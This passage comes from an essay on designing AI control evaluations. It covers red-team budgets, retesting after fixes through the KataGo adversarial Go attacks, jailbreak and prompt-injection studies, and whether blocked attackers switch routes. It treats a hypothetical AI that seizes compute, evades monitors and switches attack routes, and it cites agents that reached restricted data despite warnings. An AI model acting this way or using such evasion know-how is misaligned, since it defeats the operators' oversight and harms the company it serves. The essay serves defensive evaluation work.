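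The worked example used the best remaining route to set the risk, which assumes that the attacker knows only how well each route does on average. The per-task measure is appropriate if the attacker can tell beforehand which route will work on the task at hand, or can try several without penalty. An AI system that reads the code and the list of reviewers before deciding what to do may well be able to tell which route will work. A system that has one attempt and cannot tell will succeed 40% of the time.

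Chance can inflate the measure. A classifier usually gives the same answer whenever it sees the same image, but an AI agent may behave differently each time. Imagine five routes that each succeed 20% of the time on every task, purely by luck. A team that tries each route once per task will find at least one success on

$$1 - 0.8^5 = 67\%$$

of tasks. Yet an attacker with one attempt would succeed only 20% of the time, whichever route he picked. The remedy is to choose the best route for each task from one set of attempts and then score that choice on fresh attempts. In this example the score would fall back to 20%.

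The jailbreak experiment suggests that choosing an attack per task matters more for language models than for image classifiers. With image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues found that the strongest single attack often came very close to the per-task figure, though they still advised reporting the per-task figure. In the jailbreak experiment, the top attack in the historical ranking succeeded on 36% of requests against GPT-5.2. Trying up to five attacks in ranked order raised that to 77%, so a tester who stopped at the first attack would have missed more than half of the successes. Some of the gain may come from having more attempts, and the five were different attacks rather than different routes in the sense used here.

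Giving the red team more freedom costs money, though. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, compares attackers who must follow a list of permitted strategies with attackers who may rewrite their attempts freely. The freer attackers often succeed more, but they can need hundreds of runs for each task. An evaluator who can't afford this on every task could let the team rewrite its attempts freely on a random sample of tasks and use a narrower test on the rest.

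### People and automated search

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy had worked against all 13 defences and each attack had needed careful tuning. Five years later, Nasr and colleagues used programs to search for attacks, but people still decided which kind of attack to use on each defence and how to score it.

They also compared the automated search with human attackers. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, without knowing that some of the models might have defences. Both the participants and the search attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

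The participants' 100% is a per-task measure with participants in place of routes. It counts a scenario as broken if any one of perhaps several hundred people broke it, while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that several independent runs would probably have helped the search a lot, and that participants put more effort into some scenarios than others. The comparison supports using a crowd over one run of a program, but it is weak evidence that a typical skilled person beats a program.

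The defences would look much stronger if success were counted per submission instead of per scenario. Only 0.4% of submissions succeeded against one model with the MELON defence, and 0.0% succeeded against another. The 0.0% is presumably rounded, since the paper also says that participants beat every challenge. Many submissions come from beginners or from people who send the same thing repeatedly, so a low rate per submission is weak evidence of how well the best attacker would do.

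By 2026 the advantage may have moved from human red teams to AI agents. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) say that human red-teaming is close to saturation and now finds little. Fewer than 1% of attacks from a large public contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues then built a group of cooperating AI agents, organised in teams that each begin with a suggested strategy but may abandon it. These agents' attacks succeeded reliably, even against models that had looked robust on public tests.

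The figure below 1% comes from what Kurakin and colleagues call transfer attacks, which people had devised earlier against other models. Replaying them is closer to a static test than to a new contest, so we can't infer from it how a fresh human team would do. The success rates of the new attacks are not rates of serious harm either, because the researchers wanted to measure whether a model follows planted instructions at all. The attacks' goals were random, harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, and the researchers had switched off the protections around Gemini that lie outside the model.

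People and programs have each found attacks that the other missed, so a designer who can afford both should use both and pool their results for each task. A designer who can afford only one can at least report which one was used.

### Set a budget and publish it

Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who takes as long as necessary to find the best attack. Athalye and colleagues say that a defence that takes ten seconds of computing to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues similarly say that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can beat it in a day. They make an exception for codes that would take more computing power to break than anyone could assemble.

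Results depend on the budget. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection defences, ran two trained attackers on a budget matched to its own and then on the larger budgets their developers had published. With the larger budgets, both attackers did better against nearly every defence, and one did much better. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), ten attempts per goal were enough to succeed on all 50 test goals against a small model and on 96% of them against a larger one. Doubling the attempts to 20 added very little.

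Carlini and colleagues suggest this doubling as a general check. If twice the effort finds more, the first budget was too small. If it doesn't, that method has probably reached its limit, but another method may still find more. The automated search in the 2025 study usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so doubling its budget from 400 to 800 would probably have seemed to prove that 400 was enough. Yet people succeeded in the 31% of scenarios where the search failed.

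The objection to all this is that an unlimited red team describes no real adversary. Someone attacking an image classifier can often practise on his own copy for as long as he likes, with nobody watching. An AI system inside a company may lose its access the first time a monitor catches it. Suppose each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, leads to detection and shutdown 50% of the time, and otherwise fails unnoticed. A system that keeps trying until one of the first two happens will succeed with probability

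$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.50} = 9\%.$$

A red team that may make 100 attempts without penalty will succeed at least once in more than 99% of campaigns. Reporting that number as the risk would be absurd, and if the team defeats every safeguard, a developer can't use the results to tell good safeguards from bad ones.

I think the objection is right about attempts in deployment and wrong about preparation.

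If the team had little chance to practise, a capable system might do far better than 5% on its first real attempt. Evaluators can separate practice from real attempts by letting the team rehearse on a copy of the system with full feedback, then scoring a limited number of attempts under deployment conditions. Carlini and colleagues say that the adversary a test needs depends on its purpose, so matching the budget to the system the team stands in for is consistent with their advice.

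For the payment service, the rules might read as follows.

| Choice | In rehearsal | In scored attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Design and code of every safeguard | The same, but not which changes staff will spot-check |
| Feedback | Which safeguard stopped the attempt, and where | Only what the deployed system would see |
| Budget | Until a doubling of effort finds nothing new | Until the first detection that would cost the system its access |
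| Route | Free to change at any time | Free to change for each task |

If staff would investigate an alarm but leave the system running, the evaluation should keep scoring attempts after the alarm. If the company runs 500 copies and a detection shuts down only one, the budget should allow for the other 499.

A comparison of two safeguards, however, means little if one faced a stronger attacker. *AgentSecBench* (2026), another benchmark for AI agents, therefore gives every defence the same tasks and the same limited attack. This is reasonable for ranking, but the test excludes attackers who adapt over several turns, so the top-ranked defence may still be weak. A developer could use equal attack budgets to choose a safeguard, then give the red team a larger budget to attack it, and repeat the larger attack after any repair.

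Outsiders need to know the red team's budget. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report every attack and its settings, including the number of iterations. Kurakin and colleagues complain that researchers can rerun almost none of the published adaptive attackers on a new model, because most of their makers, worried about misuse, share neither the code nor the attacking model. The one open attacker they could rerun had very little success even against older models. Developers can keep the attacks private and still publish the number of attempts, the hours of human work, what the team knew and saw, and which models it used. The choice of models matters because every target that Kurakin and colleagues tested was less resistant to more capable attackers, so two hundred attempts by this year's model are not the same budget as two hundred by last year's.

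## Test again after every fix

If the red team stops the payment service and the developer then repairs the safeguard that let the attack through, the red team's results describe a system that is no longer in use. Repeating the attack that worked is the easiest way to get new results, but also the least informative.

### The procedure

A fuller retest has four steps. First, the developer makes the fix and freezes the system, so that everyone afterwards attacks the same version. Second, the evaluators rerun the old attack unchanged. Third, the red team that devised the attack gets time to adapt it. Fourth, a red team that took no part in the first test or the repair attacks the system from scratch.

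| Step | If the attack works | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the old attack | The fix doesn't work | The fix stops this attack, and perhaps nothing else |
| Let the old team adapt | The fix covers too few variations | The people who know the weakness best found no way round the fix |
| Bring in a fresh team | The fix is too narrow, or another route is open | The answer depends on how good the team was |

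Rerunning an attack takes little effort, so evaluators can keep every attack that ever worked and rerun them all after each fix. Programmers call this regression testing, and it catches fixes that reopen an old route.

The old team can tell better than anyone whether the fix removed the weakness or only one way of exploiting it. But its experience also leads it to keep attacking the same place, so the fourth step needs other people.

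A fresh team resembles a held-out test set. Machine learning researchers keep some examples out of training and use them afterwards to check whether the model has learned something general or has memorised its training examples. Repairing a safeguard until the known attacks fail is similar to training on those attacks, so only attacks that played no part in the repair can show whether the fix is general.

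A fresh red team, like a held-out test set, is good for only one use. Once the developer has fixed what the team found, its attacks should be treated as training examples, and the next retest needs new people. Colleagues whom the old team trained, and who use its tools, are not very independent of it. A developer who expects three rounds of repair should hold three teams in reserve or split one large group at the start. Each new team can know the full design of the safeguards, but it should see the old team's notes only after its own search, because they would steer it towards routes that the developer has already repaired.

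A held-out set is usually a random sample of the cases a model will meet, so the error rate on it estimates the error rate in use. The comparison with a fresh red team is limited because nobody can draw a random sample of future attackers. If a fresh team succeeds, the evaluators know the system is still open to attack, but they learn much less if the team fails.

### What happened to KataGo

The clearest measurements of this sequence come from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo is an open-source program that learned Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it explores possible continuations, up to a set number of "visits" (roughly, positions examined). The December 2023 version played at a superhuman level with 64 visits.

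Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat the June 2022 version of KataGo. These attackers could query KataGo's neural network as often as they liked but could not see inside it. The first one tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After 0.13% as much training as KataGo, it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did no search, but the trick otherwise worked only when KataGo's search was very shallow.

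The researchers blocked this attack with a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. They then ran the same training method again, and the new attacker learned to lead KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then capture the whole ring. KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million, although the attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it. In the worked example, the remaining routes were weaker than the blocked one, but here the next weakness was far more serious because it survived deep search. The researchers found it only because they retested.

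In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to include positions from the cyclic attack in its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, report that the defended program never lost to the original attacker. A developer who stopped at the rerun would have declared the problem solved. The researchers instead fine-tuned the old attacker, which means that they continued its training, this time against the defended program. Its win rate went from 0% to 92%, for 8% of the compute that the defence had used. (The first version of the paper gave these figures as 91% and 19%.)

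The developers and the researchers went through this cycle several times. The table shows how much further training each attacker received, in days on one V100 graphics processor, and how often it then won.

| KataGo version | Its training against the cyclic attack | Attacker's further training | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 2,223 days (from scratch) | 97% |
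| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 days | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 days | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 days | 75% |

The rerun in the last row made KataGo's fix look excellent. Its developers had added positions from the latest attacks to its training data, and the attacker that had won 65% of its games against the December version won only 3% against the May version. The researchers then fine-tuned the attacker from May 2023 against the new KataGo, and it won 75% of its games.

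The attackers differed too, so the table doesn't necessarily show that the defence became weaker with practice. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December attacker learned slowly because it trained against a long series of opponents and happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack.

All of these attackers descended from the original cyclic one. To find a different attack, the researchers also resumed training from an early version of the original, before it had discovered the cyclic attack, this time against the KataGo of December 2023. This attacker learned the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. It won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it did worse against deeper search. KataGo's developer found that older versions also misjudged such positions, so this weakness, like route D, existed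 before anyone repaired the first one.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues also automated the whole cycle. In each round, they trained KataGo by having it play the latest attacker in 18% of its games and itself in the rest. They then trained the attacker against the hardened KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, losing only a few per cent of its games. It remained superhuman, though its rating fell by about 107 points at 4,096 visits.

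KataGo's training data still contained the games from every previous round. The researchers had not planned this, but they think it helped each version keep beating the old attackers, which is a good reason to keep an archive of attacks.

The final KataGo then faced attackers from outside the cycle, which the paper calls "validation" adversaries, a term borrowed from held-out testing. The first had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo and started from the same early stage as the gift attacker. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the compute that went into the final KataGo. The second won 91%, but it was less new because it started from the finished cyclic attacker.

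At 4,096 visits the result reversed. The two new attackers won 4% and 5% of games, while the ninth attacker in the series, which had adapted to one repair after another, won 59%, and still won 42% at 65,536 visits. Evaluators who had used only fresh attackers at deep search would have judged KataGo nearly safe. The ninth attacker had also received much more training, 7,337 processor-days against 1,401 and 2,434, so its experience with earlier repairs may not explain the whole gap. Even so, testing with a fresh team can't replace having the old team try to adapt.

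A new design did not remove the weakness either. The researchers trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type was to blame. A fine-tuned attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a network that combines the two types. On 24 games from the 2022 attack, the attack's chance of success fell from 70% to 24%. But the set of games was fixed, so this test corresponds to the rerun in the procedure and doesn't show how an attacker trained against the new network would do. The professional Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 win over KataGo in July 2026 also provides little evidence about this weakness, because he played with a two-stone head start in a test of ordinary strength (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026).

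### Variations on one weakness

After the passing trick, the two groups of experiments produced 17 attackers, counting the nine in the series. All of them except the gift attacker used a cyclic attack. The cyclic attacks differed in the size of the ring, its position and the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player. Tseng and colleagues say that anyone who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but KataGo did not generalise in this way.

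After each successful attack, the developer should ask whether it is a variation on one already repaired. If it is, the earlier fix was too narrow, and another fix of the same kind will probably be too narrow as well. The rule against early passing worked better. Wang and colleagues checked the next attacker's games and found that it never won by the passing trick. The rule removed an action, whereas training on cyclic positions taught KataGo to recognise examples of a danger. Two cases can't establish a general law, but developers face the same choice with AI agents. For the payment service, a developer could withdraw the AI system's permission to change live code or train a monitor on the red team's last ten attacks, but the monitor is more likely to miss variations on those attacks.

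A variation that works does as much harm as a new attack, so it counts fully towards the risk. Whether an attack is a variation or new matters for choosing the fix.

An attacker that has found a working attack has little reason to look for others, and Tseng and colleagues think some of their attackers may have got stuck refining the first one they found. One successful campaign, meaning one complete red-team effort from a fresh start, may therefore reveal only one of several weaknesses. Instead of waiting months for the repair, evaluators can ask the team to continue with that attack ruled out, much as the rule against passing forced the Go attacker to look elsewhere.

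### Measure the cost to break

Researchers eventually beat every version of KataGo in these experiments. "Broken" is therefore the right verdict on all of them, and it is no help to a developer who wants to know whether the repairs achieved anything. The cost to break is more useful. For a chosen success rate $q$, it is

$$C_q = \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \ \text{effort that method } m \text{ needs to succeed at rate } q,$$

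where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all methods an attacker could use. Tseng and colleagues measure effort as training compute and allow the attacker no more computing per move than the defender. A red team made up of people could count hours of work or the number of attempts.

Nobody can try every method, so a test gives only an upper bound on the time needed to break a safeguard. If one team breaks it in 40 hours, a cleverer team might do it in four. Assurance requires a lower bound on that time, just as it requires an upper bound on risk, but testing one route gives only a lower bound on risk. Evaluators should therefore write "at most 40 hours" rather than "an attacker would need 40 hours".

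The compute needed to find a new attack also depends on how much the defended system searches before each move. Against the KataGo that had gone through nine rounds, the first new attacker was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 processor-days, less than the original attacker had needed to beat the undefended program. The nine rounds seem to have added very little protection at that setting. At 4,096 visits, the same attacker stopped improving at a 4% win rate, so the rounds had added a good deal of protection against it. A single figure would hide this difference, so evaluators should report the compute needed at each setting the developer might use.

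The measured effort of an attack also depends heavily on what evaluators count. The attacker that beat the vision transformer needed 409 processor-days of fine-tuning, or 2,632 including the training of the attacker it started from. The second figure is 467% of the defender's own training, but the defender had received only 563 processor-days. A percentage of the defence's compute can be high because the attack used a lot of compute or because the defence used little. Reports should therefore give the absolute effort, both from scratch and starting from known attacks. The lower figure is the relevant one if a real attacker could learn about the earlier attacks.

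The effort needed to break a whole system is the effort needed on its easiest route, as with Schneier's safe. Suppose the red team first stopped the payment service after two days of work on route A. After the fix, the same team needs twelve days on route A, but a new team gets in by another route in three. The fix multiplied the measured time on route A by six, while the upper bound on the time needed to break the whole system rose only from two days to three.

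Whether three days is enough depends on the attacker. An AI system that can practise unnoticed for months could spend three days or twelve on an attack. The effort needed to break the protocol is most useful for comparing fixes and tracking their progress. It supports a safety argument only alongside evidence about how much effort the real system could put in.

### When to stop

Retesting has no clear stopping point, because a red team whose progress has levelled off may still find a successful attack. In the Go experiments, the original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred processor-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked. In the seventh of the nine rounds, the researchers planned to stop after 200 million training steps but continued because the win rate began to climb faster at 190 million. The new attacker levelled off at 4% even though the ninth attacker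 in the series shows that strong attacks existed at that setting. Tseng and colleagues conclude that they couldn't predict whether more training would have changed anything.

Stopping at the first retest that the system passes is worse. Suppose some route remains open, each fresh team has a 70% chance of finding it, and the developer's fixes after each defeat do nothing at all. In up to five retests, the chance that at least one team fails is

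$$1 - 0.7^5 = 83\%.$$

A developer who keeps running campaigns until a red team fails will therefore probably get a pass for a system that never improved. If the rule requires two failures in a row, the chance falls to 27%. Either way, the report has to include every campaign, because a reader who sees only the last one can't tell whether the system improved or passed by chance.

Most developers will stop because they run out of money. KataGo's ninth defended version, for example, was the last one the researchers trained before they used up their computing budget. This is a legitimate reason to stop, as long as they state it in the report and nobody presents it as evidence that no attacks remain.

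A better rule is one the evaluators write down before the first retest. They could require two fresh teams in succession to fail against the same frozen version, each with several times the budget that the last successful attack used. Every attack in the archive would also have to fail on that version. The number of teams and the size of their budgets are matters of judgement, and both should rise with the harm at stake. If a safeguard changes afterwards, every attack route that goes through it needs testing again. After any other change, rerunning the archived attacks may be enough.

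Retesting after every fix takes a lot of work. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 5,114 processor-days to train attackers and 282 to train KataGo to resist them, a ratio of 18 to 1. The ratio could be very different for human red teams and ordinary software, but a developer who plans three months of repairs and a week of retesting should at least have a reason to expect the attack to take less time than the repairs.

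If three fixes in a row have each failed against a variation on the same attack, a fourth of the same kind will probably fail too. The developer can instead remove the permission that the attack relies on, put a safeguard at a point that all the variations have to pass, or decide against using the system for that purpose.

### How much a board game can tell us about AI agents

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they expected it to be easier to defend than open-ended work. A game has a clear winner, each player has a limited set of legal moves, and a program can in principle become harder to exploit without playing worse. They argue that defenders who struggle in Go will probably struggle more elsewhere.

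That argument is about making a single model robust, and a control evaluation tests a larger system. KataGo had almost no protection beyond its own play, whereas a company can also use access limits, human reviewers and separate monitors, which may not share the model's blind spots. The Go attackers could also lose any number of practice games against a frozen copy without penalty. The 81% and 91% figures show what an attacker can achieve after extensive practice against a defender that doesn't adapt, so they can't be used to estimate how often an AI agent would get past its safeguards.

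Some evidence from outside Go supports this order of events. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a defended agent's robustness collapsed in the strategy game StarCraft II once the researchers changed the number of hostile agents and retrained them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for language models. After one was trained against an attacking model, the success rates of three other jailbreak methods fell from 45–62% to 7–25%.

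The finding that nearly every new attack was a variation on an old one is probably the least safe to apply to AI control evaluations. An AI agent with access to code, messages and other copies of itself can take many more kinds of action than a Go player, who can only place a stone or pass. A new red team may therefore be more likely to find a different route.

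## Judge how readily a blocked attacker would switch

The attackers in the Go experiments never gave up, because researchers kept retraining them. A real attacker whose route stops working might look for another, wait for a better moment or drop the plan. Rating a system by the attacker's best remaining route assumes that every blocked attacker switches. If many would give up instead, this rating overstates the risk, and a developer may hold back a system that is safe enough. Economists and criminologists have studied for decades whether people switch when they are blocked, and they give rather different answers.

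### Metal detectors and hijackings

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings became much rarer. The economist Walter Enders suspected that hijackers had switched to other kinds of attack. He explains to Bocchino in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a University of Alabama article, that terrorist groups, like firms, have limited money and people. When one type of attack requires more of either, he expects them to switch to similar types.

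Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this idea on attacks by transnational terrorists, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. Their method predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type, and then checks whether the numbers shifted when a policy began. In its simplest form, the model is

$$y_t = c + A\,y_{t-1} + b\,D_t + e_t.$$

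$y_t$ lists the number of attacks of each type in quarter $t$, $c$ contains a constant for each type, and $A$ describes how last quarter's attacks affect this quarter's. $D_t$ is 0 before the metal detectors were introduced and 1 afterwards, and $e_t$ is chance variation. The numbers in $b$ measure how much the number of attacks of each type shifted when the detectors were introduced. A negative number for hijackings and a positive number for kidnappings would be consistent with attackers switching from one to the other.

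Enders and Sandler found that after metal detectors were introduced, hijackings fell, while assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Strengthening embassies had a similar long-run effect, leading to fewer building seizures and more assassinations. But incidents involving diplomats fell along with hijackings, so blocking one route can also reduce attacks by another.

### How much the terrorism data can bear

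Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven evaluations with at least a moderately rigorous design. Five of these covered airport security, including the 1993 study. Pooling their findings gave these averages:

| Outcome | Average change per unit of time | 95% confidence interval |
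|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Other attacks | +6.75 | +3.68 to +9.82 |
| All findings together | −0.96 | −2.91 to +1.00 |

CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to research on crime prevention, reports that the review found about 6.8 more non-hijacking events per unit of time and no significant effect on the total number of events. It still rates airport screening "Promising", because the rating covers only hijackings, the route that screening blocks, and leaves out attacks by other routes.

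The interval in the bottom row of the table runs from about three fewer events to one more, so "no significant effect" doesn't mean that the total stayed the same. We also can't tell from the −0.96 whether terrorists carried out more or fewer attacks overall, because it is an average over separate findings, some about hijackings and others about bombings, hostage-taking or deaths.

The data are weak in other ways too. One of the five studies counted attacks by month and the others by quarter, so "per unit of time" mixes months and quarters. Four of the five drew mainly on the same chronologies of terrorist incidents, and three share authors, so they are far from being five independent confirmations. Lum and colleagues say they pooled the results "for illustrative purposes only". The main database was compiled from media reports, according to Bocchino, so more news coverage of kidnappings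 could look like more kidnappings. There was also no comparison group, so anything else that changed around 1973 could have produced part of the shift.

Dividing the rise in other attacks by the fall in hijackings gives a switching rate of 108%. Dividing the ends of the two intervals gives a range from about 40% to more than 300%. The pooled data are far too imprecise to establish that the substitution was one for one, as Enders tells Bocchino, though it may have been.

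Later work on terrorism found less switching. *Unstoppable?* (Hsu, 2011) examined three counterterrorism measures using a different database and in most cases found no move to other weapons, targets or types of attack. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) returned to the metal detectors and looked only at groups that had already attacked aviation, the attackers with the most obvious reason to switch. It found a "complex set" of effects, with some other attacks increasing and others decreasing.

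Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, studied attacks on American targets from 1994 to 2013. Attacks fell both at home and abroad after the security measures that followed 11 September 2001. If those measures had merely pushed terrorists elsewhere, attacks abroad should have risen. Hsu and colleagues point out that most groups hostile to the United States fight in local conflicts and that few can operate far from home. However, their study compares the years before and after a single date, so other changes after 2001 may have contributed to the fall.

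### What criminologists found

Criminologists have far more cases to work with. When they evaluate a local measure against crime, they check whether offenders moved to other places, targets, times, methods or types of offence. They also look for the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, where crime falls beyond the area or targets that the measure protected. This may happen because offenders don't know how far the measure reaches, or because they decide that crime in the area is no longer worth the effort.

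Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations that allowed such a check. Many of these examined more than one kind of movement, as the counts reported by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, in *The Evidence on Displacement*, show:

| What might have changed | Times examined | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
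| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (35%) | 5 (16%) |
| Total | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Nearby crime therefore fell more often than it rose. In the thirteen evaluations with enough data to compare the size of the effects, less crime moved elsewhere than was prevented, on average. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits*, reached a similar conclusion about policing focused on particular places. They call displacement "far from inevitable" and consider diffusion more likely.

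Guerette and Bowers found signs of displacement in 26% of examinations. This is not the share of blocked offenders who switch, because an examination counts once whether one burglar moved or all of them did. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers looked for evidence "consistent with" displacement, and it offers the numbers only as a general guide.

The near tie between displacement and diffusion also comes from the examinations of place. Without them, displacement appears in 84 of 300 examinations (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). A change of method is probably the closest match to a change of attack route, and in that category displacement outnumbers diffusion by 11 cases to 6. These cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they give a developer little reason to expect that blocking one route will protect the others.

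Some displacement also does not appear in the evaluators' data. Offenders may move to a district whose data the evaluators lack, or to offences that victims seldom report, such as shoplifting. Evaluators of an AI system have the same problem if the system moves from a route with good logs to one with none.

### Who gives up and who carries on

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing attributes the mixed results to how motivated offenders are, which other crimes they know how to commit, and what opportunities they have. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to cross town when the local supermarket improves its security. Career criminals and people paying for a drug addiction are more likely to find an alternative. Even they may need time to learn a new method or scout a new area, so crime can fall for a while before it returns.

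When the authorities in London closed streets and stepped up policing around a street prostitution market, researchers found little evidence that the women moved elsewhere. Many had taken up the work because it was an easy way to earn money, and they left it when it became harder. Cash machine crime also fell in New York and Los Angeles after tighter security in the early 1990s, without a visible move to bank robbery. Bank robbery is also a way to get cash, but it takes different skills and carries different risks.

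Terrorists are presumably more committed than shoplifters, but they don't always switch either, so motivation can't explain everything. Hsu and colleagues' account of attacks abroad suggests that some groups lacked the means to switch. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the attacker would want another route and whether it could use one.

### Put the switching share into the calculation

For a population of attackers, the expected number of successes after a block is

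$$S = N \times s \times p,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts that would have gone by the blocked route, $s$ is the share that switch, and $p$ is the success rate on the next route. Multiplying $S$ by the average loss from a success gives the harm. With 100 attempts and a next route that works 10% of the time, the result is 5 successes if half switch and 10 if all do.

If the old route worked 40% of the time, 100 attempts produced 40 successes before the block. The block therefore prevents 35 successes if half the attempts switch routes and 30 if all of them do. Even with full switching, a block is still useful if the next route is much harder.

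The success rate on the next route can matter more than the switching share. If the red team missed a route that works 30% of the time, like D in the worked example, switching to it half the time gives 15 successes, compared with 10 from always switching to the 10% route. A developer may therefore do better to look for more routes than to spend weeks arguing over whether $s$ is 50% or 80%.

The formula makes some simplifications. It assumes that attackers who don't switch give up. If the other 50 attackers keep trying the old route, which still works 2% of the time, they add one success. Attackers who switch may also do worse at first than a red team that has practised the new route for weeks.

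The number of attempts, $N$, may change as well. Lum and colleagues report that military retaliation was followed by more terrorist attacks in the short run, so a response to attackers can increase $N$. In software, an attempt may take so little effort that an attacker who switches to a harder route tries more often. If $N$ doubles from 100 to 200 after the block and every attempt uses the 10% route, 20 attempts succeed instead of 10.

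### When a block can raise the harm

A block cannot raise the expected harm done by an attacker who knows every route and already causes as much harm as possible. Let $h_i$ be the expected harm by route $i$, which is the success rate multiplied by the loss from a success. The attacker takes the route with the largest $h_i$. If a block has no side effects, it lowers one $h_i$ and leaves the others unchanged, so the largest either falls or stays the same.

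According to *The Trade Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), the government moves first in economic models of counterterrorism and terrorists respond to its measures, as in a Stackelberg game.

The guarantee depends on the attacker wanting exactly what the defender fears. Many attackers want something else and cause harm on the way. Suppose an AI system inside the payment company wants computing power for its own purposes and has two ways to get it:

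| Where it takes computing power | Value to the system | Loss to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Idle test machines | 10 | 1 |
| Machines that run the payment service | 8 | 50 |

The system prefers to attack the idle machines, in which case the company loses 1. If the company protects only those, the system switches to its second choice, the payment machines, and the company loses 50, so it is worse off even though the block worked. The company can avoid this by protecting the payment machines first or protecting both at once.

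Something similar may have happened with embassies. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandler concluded that terrorists who bypassed fortified buildings to attack people may have caused fewer incidents but greater human harm. That would look like an improvement in a count of incidents, which is a good reason to measure losses as well as successful attacks.

A block can also increase harm if the attacker learns from it. For example, an attacker might use a route that works 10% of the time, unaware of another that works 30% of the time. While the first route still works occasionally, the attacker has little reason to look for another. Once a block closes it, the attacker searches, finds the better route and succeeds three times as often. A block may also reveal where a monitor is or what the company most wants to protect.

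A red team that knows the full design from the start learns much less from a block. It would have found the 30% route before the fix, so the evaluators would have estimated the original risk at 30%. The apparent rise comes from comparing an uninformed attacker before the block with a better-informed one after it.

### One system with one aim

Crime statistics combine different kinds of people, so a switching share of 50% could mean that career criminals always switch and opportunists always stop. A control evaluation concerns one AI system, or many copies of it. An evaluator who supposes that this system gives up half the time when blocked is treating it as less hostile than the test is meant to assume.

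Unlike a crowd, copies of one system may also all react in the same way. If each of 100 independent attackers has a 50% chance of switching to the route that works 10% of the time, about 5 will succeed. If 100 copies all make the same choice, there is a 50% chance that they all switch and about 10 succeed, and a 50% chance that none switch and none succeed. The average is still 5, but a safety case based on 5 successes would underestimate the number about half the time.

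The other explanations for why criminals stop also seem weaker for AI systems. A burglar knows a few methods and must learn others from people or experience, whereas a language model's training data may cover many. Scouting a new area takes a burglar time, but an AI agent may inspect its surroundings quickly. Limited opportunity is an exception, because the developer decides what the system can reach.

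There is still little direct evidence on AI agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data* (2026) reports tests in which agents reached restricted data in 107 of 120 runs despite warnings, although the testers chose highly capable agents with few safeguards. By contrast, IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* relays Anthropic's statement that its latest model stopped pursuing its target after recognising that it had reached the real internet. That is a company's account of its own model, and a control evaluation can't rely on a model choosing to stop.

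It is therefore sensible to start by assuming that an AI system will switch routes every time it is blocked. A developer can argue that it would switch less often, but the argument should hold even if the system is hostile. The developer therefore can't rely on the model usually stopping when told to, but could argue that it lacks the permissions any other route would need, if the map of routes is good enough to support that claim.

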